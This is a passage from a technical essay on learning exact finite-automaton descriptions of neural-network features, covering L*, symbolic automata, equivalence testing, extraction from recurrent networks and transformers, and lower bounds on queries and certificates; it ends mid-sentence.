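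This is still feasible for one small feature. Getting the answers takes about 151,000 runs on texts of at most four tokens, or two and a half minutes at 1,000 runs a second. But a feature with 66 states would need between 3.3 million and 13 million queries at the rates that Vaandrager and colleagues observed, and a model has many features. Memory is also an obstacle. Their prototype failed on an industrial model with 3,410 states and 78 inputs because the tree would have needed about 25 million nodes. The industrial model has about 266,000 combinations of state and input, less than twice as many as the three-state if–then automaton has over GPT-2's tokens.

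Symbolic automata provide a shorter description. Each transition carries a condition that covers a whole set of symbols, and the conditions can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Habermehl and Loulergue (2026), in *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras*, give the example of text in the UTF-16 character encoding, for which an ordinary automaton needs 2^16 transitions from every state. The if–then feature needs only eight conditions:

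| State | Condition on the next token | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | "if" | B |
| A | anything else | A |
| B | "then" | C |
| B | "." | A |
| B | anything else | B |
| C | "then" | C |
| C | "." | A |
| C | anything else | B |

The learner now has to find the conditions as well as the states. Argyros and D'Antoni's *The Learnability of Symbolic Automata* gives an algorithm for this, MAT*, which treats each condition as a separate learning problem. MAT* takes as input another algorithm that can learn the conditions from membership and equivalence queries. When this inner algorithm makes a membership query, such as whether "cat" belongs to the condition that leads from B to A, MAT* answers it by querying the feature on "if cat", with and without suffixes that separate the states. A counterexample to the whole automaton can reveal a missing state or a mistake in one of the conditions.

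Exactness therefore depends on whether the inner learner can identify the conditions exactly. *Inferring Symbolic Automata* (Fisman, Frenkel and Zilles, 2023) shows that efficient learning is impossible without this. For example, if a feature is active only on certain one-token strings, its automaton contains a single nontrivial condition, so learning the automaton means learning that condition.

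How hard this is depends on which sets of tokens the conditions may describe. If the symbols have an order and every condition is a range, such as "numbers below 100", binary search between a number inside the range and one outside it finds a boundary quickly. Token numbers in a language model are ordered, but we have little reason to expect a feature's tokens to form a few ranges. The conditions could instead be any logical combination of token properties, such as beginning with a space or containing a digit. Fisman and colleagues' criterion rules out efficient learning in general for symbolic automata of that type. The learner can still test every token in a finite vocabulary, so their result limits how much work the conditions can save.

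*Learning Symbolic Automata* shows that if two alphabets have learnable conditions, so do their disjoint union and the alphabet of pairs with one symbol from each. A learner could therefore use ranges for number tokens and a different type of condition for words.

A more natural assumption for the if–then feature is that, from each state, most tokens lead to the same next state, with a few exceptions. The learner can start by guessing that there are no exceptions and add one whenever a counterexample reveals it. In state B, the exceptions are "then" and the full stop, so two counterexamples could correct a guess that every token leads back to B. This avoids nearly all the membership queries, but it relies on equivalence queries to check the other tokens. With membership queries alone, the learner would in the worst case have to try almost the whole vocabulary to find an unknown exception.

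A learner could also group the tokens in advance and test one from each group. This is exact only if swapping tokens within a group never changes the feature's answer. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "if" and "If", with and without a leading space. Suppose the feature treats "If" like "if", but the learner has grouped "If" with "cat". If it tests only "cat" from that group, it will wrongly conclude that the feature is inactive on "If x then". Even after the learner has found the three states, checking the grouping means testing each token in each state, which still takes nearly all of the 300,000 queries.

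### One wrong answer

L* never rechecks a membership answer. Suppose that in the if–then run the learner wrongly records the feature as active on "x then", and that the other 22 answers are correct. The row for x becomes "no, yes", the same as the row for state B, instead of "no, no". The table is still closed and consistent, so nothing in it reveals the error. The resulting hypothesis moves from A to B on x, as if x were an "if", and is wrong on infinitely many strings, including "x x then" and ". x then".

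A correct equivalence query may return "x then", which contradicts the table and exposes the mistake. But if the same faulty source also checks the hypothesis, it treats the wrong answer for "x then" as correct. The learner then receives some other counterexample, such as "x x then", and starts adding states to account for x acting like "if" in one string and not in others. It ends with the smallest automaton for the feature with "x then" as an exception, which has six states instead of three. Over GPT-2's full alphabet, an error rate of one in 100,000 would produce about three wrong answers in a run of this length.

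Repeating a query helps if the errors are random. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* gives an algorithm that still learns exactly when random noise corrupts some outputs, though its running time grows as the noise rate approaches one half. A systematic error, however, recurs each time the query is repeated. For example, if a program joins a prefix and a suffix as text before tokenising them, the tokeniser can merge characters across the join, and the model then receives a different string from the one in the table. Joining them as lists of tokens avoids this.

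Strings whose activation is very close to the threshold t are harder to handle, because rounding differences between computers can change the answer. The learner could mark these strings as "don't care", but ordinary L# cannot process such answers. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (Laumen, Snel and Vaandrager, 2026) describes a version that can. This version uses a constraint solver to find a smallest automaton that fits all the definite answers, then queries for a counterexample among the strings with definite answers.

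The drawback is that several smallest automata may fit all the definite answers. The search is also harder, because even deciding whether an automaton with a given number of states can separate two regular languages is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Still, the algorithm solved almost all the benchmarks in one standard set within 200 seconds each. A learner could use it to treat strings beyond the context window as "don't care" too.

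## Substitutes for the equivalence query

L* relies on equivalence queries, which running the model cannot answer. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) points out that, for any finite set of tests, some machine passes them all but still differs from the hypothesis, so no such set can fully replace equivalence queries. To stop, a learner must either accept a description that is probably close to correct or use knowledge about the feature that does not come from querying it.

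A learner cannot skip this check. Consider a variant of the if–then feature in which two x's in a row cancel an earlier "if", so that it is active on "if x then" but not on "if x x then". This variant needs four states, but it gives the same answers as the original on all 23 strings that L* queried. L* therefore proposes the three-state automaton for the variant too, and only a counterexample can reveal the fourth state.

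### Random strings

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin proposed random testing for cases where a human expert supplies the answers, since an expert who can classify examples may be unable to judge whether a whole description is correct. The learner chooses a probability distribution over strings, draws strings from it and compares the hypothesis with the feature on each one. If they disagree on a string, that string is the counterexample. If they agree on all of a set number of strings, the learner accepts the hypothesis.

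To work out how many strings to draw, let ε be the smallest unacceptable error rate. If a hypothesis has an error rate of at least ε, one random string fails to reveal an error with probability at most 1 − ε. The probability that q independent strings all fail to reveal one is at most (1 − ε)^q ≤ e^(−εq).

The learner may test several hypotheses, and each test is another chance to accept a bad one. Let δ be the total risk that the learner is willing to take. It does not know in advance how many hypotheses it will test, so it allows a risk of δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and δ/2^i for the i-th. These risks never add up to more than δ. Setting e^(−εq) equal to δ/2^i and solving for q gives the number of strings for the i-th hypothesis:

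q = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up.

The learner then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never accepting a hypothesis with an error rate of ε or more. Leslie Valiant introduced this criterion, called probably approximately correct (PAC) identification, in 1984.

For ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 1,000 × (4.605 + 0.693), or about 5,300 strings for the first hypothesis. Each later hypothesis needs 693 more than the one before. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) shows that the total number of strings sampled over a run grows with the square of the number of hypotheses. A feature with 66 states could take 66 hypotheses and about 1.8 million strings.

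Increasing the confidence by reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the first test to only 14,509 strings. The number of strings grows much faster with accuracy, because it is inversely proportional to ε.

This matters for features that are rarely active. If a feature is active on one string in a million, the hypothesis "never active" passes a test of 5,300 strings with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^5,300, or about 99.5%. The hypothesis is well within the allowed error rate of almost one in a thousand, but it is wrong on every string where the feature is active. Setting ε to one in a million would require 5.3 million strings for the first hypothesis alone.

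The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the learner sampled from. If the learner draws ten-token strings, choosing each token uniformly from the four symbols of the if–then example, the feature is active on about one string in eight, so the learner finds a counterexample to "never active" almost immediately. Random strings also easily distinguish the lapsing feature from the three-state automaton, since the two disagree on about one long random string in 88.

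The feature is active only on strings that end in "then" and also contain an "if". If the learner instead draws tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, about 3.6 strings in a billion meet this condition. The hypothesis "never active" now passes the same test with probability 99.998%, although the feature has not changed.

Passages from books and web pages contain "if" followed by "then" far more often than random tokens do, so they test this behaviour better. However, they leave out strings that nobody writes. The learner could also draw half of its tests from texts known to activate the feature. The hypothesis that the feature is never active would then fail almost immediately, but the measured error rate would apply only to this artificial mixture.

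A guarantee for one distribution carries over to another only if the two are similar. If no string is more than c times as likely under the second distribution as under the first, an error rate below ε under the first guarantees one below cε under the second. With ε = 0.001, this bound is useless once c reaches 1,000, because cε is then at least 1.

### A limit on the number of missing states

Engineers face the same problem in conformance testing, where they test a device against its specification. The classic solution is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently in the 1970s. It gives an exact answer if the tester knows how many states the specification could be missing.

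*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and extends it to other kinds of automata. The method uses two sets of strings, both of which include the empty string. The state cover C contains, for each state of the hypothesis, a string that leads to it. The characterisation set W contains enough continuations to distinguish every pair of states. Each test consists of a string from C, then up to k + 1 arbitrary symbols, then a string from W. If the feature and the hypothesis agree on every test, and the feature's smallest automaton has at most k more states than the hypothesis, then they agree on all strings.

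L* has already found both sets. In the if–then run, the upper prefixes of its table (the empty string, "if" and "if then") form C, and its columns (the empty string and "then") form W. With k = 0, the tests are exactly the 23 strings in the table. If three states were known to be enough, the learner could therefore stop without further queries. With k = 1, the tests include "if x x then" ("if" from C, "x x" in the middle and "then" from W), which exposes the lapsing feature.

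*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) sets out a two-step proof that these tests suffice for machines with outputs on their transitions.

1. Let the hypothesis have n states. The strings in C lead to n different states of the feature's automaton, because the continuations in W get different answers after them. At most k other states remain. A shortest route from the n known states to one of the others never visits a state twice, so it takes at most k symbols. Strings from C followed by up to k symbols therefore reach every state of the feature's automaton.
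2. Match each of these states with the hypothesis state that gives the same answers on W. There is exactly one, because W distinguishes all the hypothesis states. One further symbol takes the feature and the hypothesis to new states, and the tests show that these also agree on W, so they match too. Both automata begin in matching states and continue to match after every symbol. Since W contains the empty string, matching states give the same yes-or-no answer.

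This is much cheaper than querying every string up to the length limit of 2n − 2. For automata with up to four states, that limit is six symbols, which means 5,461 strings over the four symbols of the example. The W-method needs 126 tests. The number of tests still grows very quickly with k:

| Extra states allowed | Tests over four symbols | Tests over 50,257 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 301,548 |
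| 1 | 126 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 510 | 7.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9 | 8,388,606 | 6.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

The figure for one extra state is 3 × (1 + 50,257 + 50,257²) × 2. The counts include some strings more than once, so the first row shows 30 tests instead of 23. Since each run also covers every prefix, about 7.6 billion runs are enough for one extra state, which takes 88 days at 1,000 runs a second. Allowing for nine extra states is reasonable, because a feature that stops tracking an "if" after ten x's in a row, instead of two, has 12 states, nine more than the hypothesis.

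Test suites of this kind grow polynomially with the size of the hypothesis and exponentially with the number of extra states, as *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) explains. The alphabet size is the base of the exponential, so researchers have tried to insert fewer symbols. Kruger and colleagues leave out symbols that seem to do nothing. For a toy coffee machine with four inputs, two of which have no effect in the hypothesis, this reduces the suite for two extra states from 112 tests to 12.

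However, in their general definition the last two inserted symbols still range over the whole alphabet. This leaves at least 1.5 × 10¹⁰ tests for the if–then feature, and the smaller suites reduce the number of tests only from the second extra state onwards. These suites are exact only under assumptions about the machine. Kruger and colleagues point out that a tester cannot check these assumptions from the machine's answers alone, so they combine several suites and favour those that have already produced counterexamples.

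*Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (2026) uses a finite set of representative inputs for both learning and testing. If "cat" could represent all 50,254 tokens that x stands for, 126 tests would be enough to allow for one extra state. As with grouping tokens during learning, this method is exact only if the grouped tokens behave alike, and here they must do so even in the state that the learner has not found.

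The learner also needs a reason to choose a particular k. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) treats the number of extra states as the measure of uncertainty about the machine under test. An engineer may know roughly how complicated a bank card's software is, but for a neural feature, the only limit on the number of states guaranteed in advance comes from the lookup table over all strings in the context window, and it is far too large to use.

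### Splitting a recurrent network's states

Someone who has the network can examine its internal computations as well as its answers. The first successful use of this idea with L* was on recurrent networks, the standard networks for text before transformers. A recurrent network keeps a vector as its state. It reads a string one symbol at a time, computing each new state from the old state and the symbol, and a classifier turns the final state into yes or no. The network is therefore a deterministic automaton, but it may have infinitely many states.

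Earlier researchers grouped these vectors into regions before extraction began. In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided every dimension into equal intervals. Even with two intervals per dimension, a 50-dimensional state has 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, 2018; extended journal version, 2022) presents a method that splits regions only when necessary.

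At each stage, the regions define a finite automaton, which Weiss and colleagues call the abstraction. Each region is one state, and one sample vector from the region determines the state's answer and its transition on each symbol. To check a hypothesis from L*, the algorithm explores the abstraction and the hypothesis in parallel, one symbol at a time, and records which hypothesis state corresponds to each region. Two kinds of conflict can occur during this comparison.

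- The network and the hypothesis give different answers on the current string. That string is a counterexample, and L* receives it.
- Two strings lead to the same region but to different hypothesis states. Some continuation distinguishes the two hypothesis states, so the algorithm adds it to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the hypothesis is wrong on either one, L* receives it as a counterexample. If the hypothesis is right on both, the region contains vectors that the network treats differently, and the algorithm splits it.

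Suppose a recurrent network has learned the if–then behaviour, and one region contains both the vector after "if" and the vector after x. The three-state hypothesis is in state B after "if" and in state A after x, and the continuation "then" distinguishes the two states. If the network accepts "if then" and rejects "x then", the hypothesis is right about both strings and the algorithm splits the region. If the network rejects "if then", that string is a counterexample.

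The first split cuts the space along ten dimensions at once, into up to 1,024 regions, because a very coarse abstraction agrees too easily with a wrong hypothesis. Each later split adds one region by fitting a curved boundary between the conflicting vectors with a support vector machine, a standard classifier. If the exploration ends without a conflict, the algorithm accepts the hypothesis. In some of the experiments, it first tests the hypothesis on up to 100 random strings.

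Weiss and colleagues tested the method on two common types of recurrent network, the GRU and the LSTM. They began with the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over the symbols 0 and 1. One of these contains all strings without "000". None of the seven needs an automaton with more than five states. For each language, the method extracted the right automaton from a trained GRU in under a second.

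They then generated 30 random automata with five or ten states over three or five symbols, and trained 180 networks on them. Average extraction times ranged from about 3 to 31 seconds. In every setting where the networks had perfect test accuracy, the extracted automata matched them on all the sampled strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. For the least accurate networks, which had learned ten-state automata with 91% and 94% accuracy, the extracted automata had about 70 states on average.

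On these small languages, the internal states were often unnecessary. Random testing with up to 1,000 strings per equivalence query also extracted all seven Tomita grammars, in about ten seconds each. The difference appeared with balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on this language until they made no mistakes on their training strings, and gave each method 400 seconds per network:

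| Network | Source of counterexamples | Agreement on training strings | Deepest nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | state splitting | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | state splitting | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

No automaton is correct at every nesting depth, so each hypothesis needed a more deeply nested counterexample. State splitting found each one within 14 seconds. Random testing drew up to 1,000 strings of each length. The string "(())" is only one of the 614,656 strings of length four over this alphabet, so random testing usually had to find nesting in longer strings filled with letters. It took 231 seconds to find its third counterexample for the LSTM.

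State splitting also found mistakes that testing had missed. The GRU for parentheses made no errors on more than 44,000 training strings, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Weiss and colleagues trained another LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within four seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random testing found no such string in 400 seconds.

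The extraction failed on the email network. After 178 seconds L* had built an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and it did not finish the next one within the time limit. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network had learned. More time helped little with other poorly trained networks. For one group of LSTMs, raising the limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the automata's average size from 116 to 810 states, but agreement with the networks rose only from about 85% to 90%.

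A completed extraction does not prove exactness either. The abstraction relies on one sample vector per region, and another vector in the same region may behave differently after a continuation the algorithm never tried. Weiss and colleagues state that even when the abstraction and the hypothesis agree, the network may still differ from them. Without the large first split and the random check, the algorithm usually accepted automata with about two states for networks trained on five- or ten-state languages. These automata matched the networks on only 54% to 75% of strings.

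They also tried drawing test strings from a network's own predictions. A GRU trained to predict the next symbol in strings with three types of bracket easily produced well-nested strings, and these gave the first counterexample in under a second. But at 57 symbols, it was too long for L* to build its next hypothesis within the 400-second limit. When they limited the samples to ten symbols, L* got through 23 hypotheses in the same time.

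### From recurrent networks to transformers

State splitting does not carry over directly to a feature in a transformer, because a transformer has no vector of fixed size whose space an algorithm could divide into regions. A recurrent network computes its next vector from only the current vector and the next symbol. In a transformer, later tokens can attend to every earlier one, so the information that the model carries forward grows with the text.

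To extract an automaton from a transformer, Yihao Zhang, Zeming Wei and Meng Sun trained a recurrent network to imitate it in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024). The imitation learned to give the same answers as the transformer and to end each string in a state close to the transformer's final vector. They then applied the method of Weiss and colleagues to the imitation, so L* queried the imitation rather than the transformer, and each counterexample was a string on which the proposed automaton disagreed with the imitation.

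They trained BERT, a transformer that reads the whole string at once instead of from left to right, on 16 regular languages. On eight of them, the extracted automaton agreed with the transformer on every test string. The results for four of the languages show how much the quality varied:

| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Imitation agrees with transformer | Automaton agrees with transformer |
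|---|---|---|---|
| no "000" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tomita 3 | 92.17% | 89.95% | 97.31% |
| parity | 50.13% | 49.94% | 99.63% |
| binary multiples of 3 | 47.83% | 65.34% | 69.11% |

Tomita 3 excludes strings in which an odd run of 1s comes before an odd run of 0s, and parity depends on whether the number of 1s is even. The parity result is strange because the automaton matched the transformer almost perfectly, even though the imitation it came from did no better than chance. A transformer that gave nearly the same answer to every string would score about 50% on a balanced test set, and a trivial automaton could match it. High agreement would then be weak evidence that the method works.

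For languages that the transformer had not fully learned, the extracted automata had around 30 states, although the languages themselves typically need fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer had memorised patterns instead of learning the rule. Errors in the imitation could also have added states, and the automaton's size does not show which explanation is right.

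More recent work avoids the imitation by going back to random testing. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, presented as work in progress, da Silva and Yovine (2026) learn grammars for languages with matched brackets using only a network's yes-or-no answers. They represent strings as trees and test each hypothesis on random trees, with the same sample-size formula. They applied this to a transformer that someone else had trained to recognise balanced parentheses over a two-symbol alphabet. Because running the model was slow, they set both ε and δ to 0.05, for which the formula requires only 74 trees for the first hypothesis.

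The first version of the learner recorded every unbalanced string as rejected without running the transformer on it. After 136 membership queries, it learned the correct two-rule grammar for balanced parentheses. In a separate check afterwards, the transformer accepted 33 of the 78 unbalanced strings that had come up.

The second version queried the transformer on unbalanced strings and used the answers. The transformer accepted 9,535 of 12,001 such queries, and the learner's automaton grew from 2 states to 53. These results show that the two-rule grammar described the transformer poorly. The fraction accepted is not an error rate, because the learner chose the queries and different trees can represent the same string. The sampling guarantee for the two-rule grammar was valid only for a target that rejects every unbalanced string by definition, which the transformer does not.

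da Silva and Yovine also tried a version of the transformer that reads from left to right, as current language models do. It rejected every non-empty string they sampled, so both learners described it with a single state.

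## How many queries exact identification needs

The limits for L* and its successors are upper limits, so a different algorithm might need far fewer queries. Counting the candidates gives a lower limit that applies to every algorithm.

A membership query returns yes or no, so q queries have at most 2^q possible sequences of answers. If two features produce the same sequence, the learner gives the same description for both. A learner that uses only membership queries therefore needs at least log₂ N of them in the worst case to identify any one of N languages, even if it chooses each query based on the earlier answers.

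### Counting the automata

If the candidates are automata with at most n states over k symbols, N is the number of different languages they accept. Domaratzki, Kisman and Shallit give upper and lower bounds on N in *On the Number of Distinct Languages Accepted by Finite Automata*.

For the upper bound, there are 2^n ways to choose the accepting states and n^(kn) ways to fill in the transition table. The names of the states other than the start state make no difference, so we can divide by (n − 1)!.

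For the lower bound, pick one symbol and choose its transitions and the accepting states so that they alone make all n states reachable and distinguishable. Let f₁(n) be the number of ways to do this, which is roughly n · 2^(n−1). The transitions on the other k − 1 symbols can then go anywhere, and every choice produces a different language. Hence

N ≥ f₁(n) · n^((k−1)n),

and the number of membership queries is at least (k − 1) · n · log₂ n, plus a smaller term.

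With three states and the four symbols of the if–then example, f₁(3) is 12, and N lies between 236,196 and 2,125,764. A learner that uses only membership queries needs at least 18 of them for some three-state feature. L* used 23 on the if–then feature, and it also received a counterexample, which can provide much more than one bit of information.

For three states over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, the counting bound gives a minimum of 238,966 queries in the worst case. The L* run would take 301,541, so no method using only membership queries can guarantee a large saving if every token might behave differently. Automata with many states leave more room for improvement, because the best upper bounds for n states and k tokens grow as kn², while the counting bound grows only as kn log n.

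For 66 states, the bound is about 20 million queries, more than the 3.3 to 13 million suggested by the rates that Vaandrager and colleagues observed on bank cards and network protocols. The figures are compatible because the bound concerns the hardest 66-state automata, and because each query to a Mealy machine returns a sequence of outputs instead of one bit. A run of a language model also returns more than one bit, since it gives the activation at every prefix. In principle, 234 runs on texts of 1,024 tokens could supply the 238,966 bits needed for three states, but a learner may not find texts that informative.

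The bound falls sharply if most tokens behave alike. Suppose all but three tokens have the same effect, as in the if–then feature, but the learner does not know which three are special. There are fewer than 2^68 such languages with at most three states, so counting rules out only learners that use fewer than about 68 queries. But a learner that uses membership queries can need far more. For example, a feature that is active on exactly one one-token string belongs to this class, and finding the token can take 50,256 queries.

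### One string among 127 trillion

Suppose a feature is active on exactly one string of three tokens. There are 50,257³, or about 1.27 × 10¹⁴, candidates, and counting gives a lower bound of 47 queries. However, a query about one string almost always gets the answer "no", which removes only that string from the list. In the worst case, every answer is "no" until one candidate remains, after 1.27 × 10¹⁴ − 1 queries. At 1,000 queries a second, this takes about 4,000 years.

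In *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (1990), Angluin calls this an argument based on passwords and credits it to *A Note on the Number of Queries Needed to Identify Regular Languages* (1981). The argument works even if the learner knows how many states the automaton has. An automaton that accepts only one string of m symbols needs m + 2 states, but there are k^m such strings, so the number of membership queries can grow exponentially with the number of states.

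One equivalence query is enough to identify a feature that is active on exactly one string. The learner proposes that the feature is never active, and the only possible counterexample is that string. Wissmann's proof that a bare "no" without a counterexample is not enough uses the same single-string languages. A researcher who finds one text in a corpus that activates the feature has, in effect, obtained this counterexample without an equivalence query.

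Equivalence queries alone are not sufficient either. Angluin proved that no learner can identify every automaton from polynomially many equivalence queries if each proposal must be an automaton of polynomial size. The proof constructs a set of candidate languages such that, for every small automaton proposed, there is a string on which almost all the candidates disagree with it. An adversary that returns this string as the counterexample refutes the proposal but rules out only the few candidates that agree with it there.

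Restricting the learner to small automata can increase the number of equivalence queries it needs. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin describes a learner that may propose any set of strings. It proposes the set of strings that more than half of the remaining candidates accept, so every counterexample eliminates at least half of them, and log₂ N equivalence queries are enough. For the single-string feature, this set is empty and has a one-state automaton, but for the candidates in the negative proof, it has no automaton of polynomial size. L* avoids this difficulty by using both membership and equivalence queries.

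### Learning from random examples alone

Someone who has a fixed collection of texts with recorded activations, but cannot run the model, can make neither kind of query. Kearns and Valiant show in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that finding even a rough description from such data may be computationally infeasible.

Their argument starts from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt any number of messages, and each ciphertext paired with its message is a labelled example of decryption. An algorithm that could learn decryption from these examples would break the encryption without the key.

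To apply this to automata, Kearns and Valiant had to make decryption very simple for someone with the key. RSA decrypts by raising the ciphertext to a secret power and taking the remainder after division by a public number. In their construction, each example contains the ciphertext and the results of squaring it repeatedly, and the label is the last bit of the message. The holder of the key only has to multiply the right squares, which a formula of polynomial size can do. An earlier result by Pitt and Warmuth then transfers the difficulty from formulas to automata that accept only strings of one fixed length.

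An efficient algorithm for learning such automata from random examples could also invert RSA, factor a certain type of product of two primes, and recognise squares modulo a product of two unknown primes. This holds even if the algorithm predicts only slightly better than guessing, and whatever form its descriptions take. No such algorithm exists, therefore, if at least one of these problems has no efficient solution. Most cryptographers believe this is the case for ordinary computers, but nobody has proved it, and a large quantum computer could solve all three.

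This is a limit on computing time. A moderate number of random examples may contain enough information to rule out every badly wrong automaton, but the learner still has to find one that fits the examples. The limit applies to learners that must succeed on every distribution of examples, so natural text might be easier.

Membership queries remove the obstacle. Kearns and Valiant point out that Angluin's algorithm learns these automata efficiently from membership queries when random examples replace its equivalence queries. Under their assumption, a learner that can run the model on chosen texts therefore has an advantage that analysis of a fixed corpus cannot match in general.

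### The size of a certificate

In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) consider how many examples are needed to identify a function f when someone who already knows f chooses them, so that no search for informative examples is needed. A certificate for f is a set of labelled inputs that f fits and no other function in the description class fits. The certificate size of f is the number of inputs in its smallest certificate.

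A learner that is always right needs at least this many membership queries to identify f, because the inputs it queries must form a certificate.

Finding a certificate can take many more queries than the certificate contains. If we know that a feature is active on exactly one three-token string, that string, labelled "active", is a complete certificate. If the class also contains the feature that is never active, that feature's certificate consists of all 1.27 × 10¹⁴ strings, labelled "inactive", because each one rules out only the feature that is active on that string.

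Back de Luca and Fountoulakis generalize this. Let g₁, g₂, …, g_T be functions in the class, and let E_i be the set of inputs on which g_i disagrees with f. Suppose these sets are nonempty and no two overlap. An example rules out g_i only if it lies in E_i, so each example rules out at most one of the functions. With fewer than T examples, at least one g_i still fits, so the certificate size of f is at least T.

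Every finite class contains at least one function with a short certificate. We can find one by picking an input on which two functions disagree, keeping the smaller group, either those that answer "yes" or those that answer "no", and repeating until one function is left. Each step removes at least half of the remaining functions, so the last one has a certificate of at most log₂ N examples, rounded up, where N is the number of functions in the class. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show how easily a slightly larger class can lose these short certificates.

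### One more gate, one more attention head

Their first result concerns threshold circuits. A threshold gate adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose that a circuit with s gates, arranged in a fixed number of layers (at least two), computes f from n input bits. Among circuits with s + 1 gates and the same number of layers, a certificate for f must include all 2^n possible inputs. This is true even if f has a short certificate among circuits with s gates.

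The proof builds 2^t rivals, one for each pattern of zeros and ones on t chosen input bits.

1. The extra gate detects the pattern. For the pattern 101, it checks whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ is at least 2. The pattern itself gives exactly 2, and any other setting of the three bits gives less.
2. The gate feeds into the circuit's output gate with a weight larger than all the other inputs combined. When the pattern is present, this forces the output to a fixed value. Otherwise the circuit works as before.
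3. The fixed value is whichever of 0 and 1 disagrees with f on at least half of the inputs that contain the pattern.

Each input contains only one of the 2^t patterns, so the rivals disagree with f on disjoint sets of inputs and the principle applies. When t = n, each pattern is a complete input, and the only certificate is the list of all 2^n inputs.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also give a function for which the effect is easy to calculate. It outputs 1 when exactly one input bit is 1 or when all n are. Two threshold gates can compute it, and among two-gate circuits its smallest certificate contains n(n − 1)/2 + 2n + 2 inputs. For n = 20, this is 232 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the class includes circuits with three gates, the certificate must contain all 1,048,576.

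Classes whose parts can each read only a little of the input are less fragile. If every gate has at most two inputs, detecting a pattern of t bits takes a number of gates proportional to t, so the bound grows only gradually as gates are added. Automata are similar, because adding one state is not enough to detect an arbitrarily long string. This is why 126 tests over four symbols were enough for the W-method to allow for one extra state. But a limit on the number of states is a strong assumption about a feature computed by a network whose parts can read the whole text at once.

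The second result is about an idealised transformer that reads a fixed number n of bits and computes with finite precision. The attention part of a transformer layer usually consists of several units called heads. In this model, each head attends only to the positions with the highest score and averages their values. Adding one head to the last layer and six coordinates to the vector at each position is enough to raise the certificate size of every function the original architecture can compute to at least 2^t, again for any t up to n. The number of layers and the precision stay the same.

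The extra head has the same function as the extra gate. Four of the new coordinates mark each position as matching the pattern, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The head gives contradicting positions a score of 2, matching positions 1 and irrelevant positions 0. If any position contradicts the pattern, all the attention goes to contradicting positions and the head returns 0. If none does, the head attends to the matching positions and returns 1. The other two coordinates carry this result to the output, where it overrides the original answer.

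Suppose a researcher knows only that a feature comes from some transformer of this enlarged type. A text of ten GPT-2 tokens takes 160 bits to write down, since each token needs 16. If the network takes those bits as input, proving from behaviour alone that a description is right requires at least 2^160 examples, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Real language models use a smoother form of attention and a different input format, so the theorem does not cover them directly.

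### Allowing a few mistakes

A researcher might accept a description that is wrong on a few inputs. Whether this helps depends on how the allowance is defined.

Suppose first that the description is allowed to be wrong on up to R inputs. A rival built on a pattern of t bits is wrong on at least 2^(n−t−1) inputs. If 2^(n−t−1) exceeds R, the certificate still has to rule out all 2^t such rivals. For n = 100 and R = 1,000,000, the patterns can have 79 bits, because each rival is then wrong on at least 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 inputs. The bound falls from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2⁷⁹, or about 6 × 10²³. If R grows only polynomially with n, the certificate size still grows exponentially.

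Certification takes far fewer examples if a fixed error rate ε is allowed. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs is exposed by any of those inputs, so some single input must expose at least a fraction ε of all such functions. Choosing that input, discarding the functions it exposes, and repeating leaves at most N(1 − ε)^q bad functions after q steps. This bound falls below 1 once q exceeds (ln N)/ε, so no bad functions remain. For circuits and transformers of polynomial size, ln N is polynomial in n, so the number of examples is too.

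Allowing a small error rate reduces the number of queries because we no longer have to rule out rival hypotheses that are wrong on only a tiny fraction of inputs. Those rivals are the reason exact certification takes so many queries. But with 100 input bits, an error rate of 1% permits more than 10²⁸ mistakes. Random testing has the same weakness when it is used in place of equivalence queries.

### Transformers that learned to add

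Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also tested whether trained networks make scattered mistakes of this kind. They trained transformers to check addition: given two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, the network should accept only if the sum is right. They trained 150 networks for each of n = 8, 10 and 12, all with four layers and about 205,000 parameters. During training, the networks also received the correct sum bit and carry for each column, which is much more guidance than ordinary training provides.

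They set aside a quarter of all pairs of numbers for testing. For every pair, they used the correct sum and the n + 1 wrong sums that differ from it in one bit. A network qualified for the final test only when it made no mistakes in two preliminary checks, one on training pairs and one on validation pairs. At ten bits, these checks contained 480,000 examples in total. The final test then went through every example from the held-out pairs:

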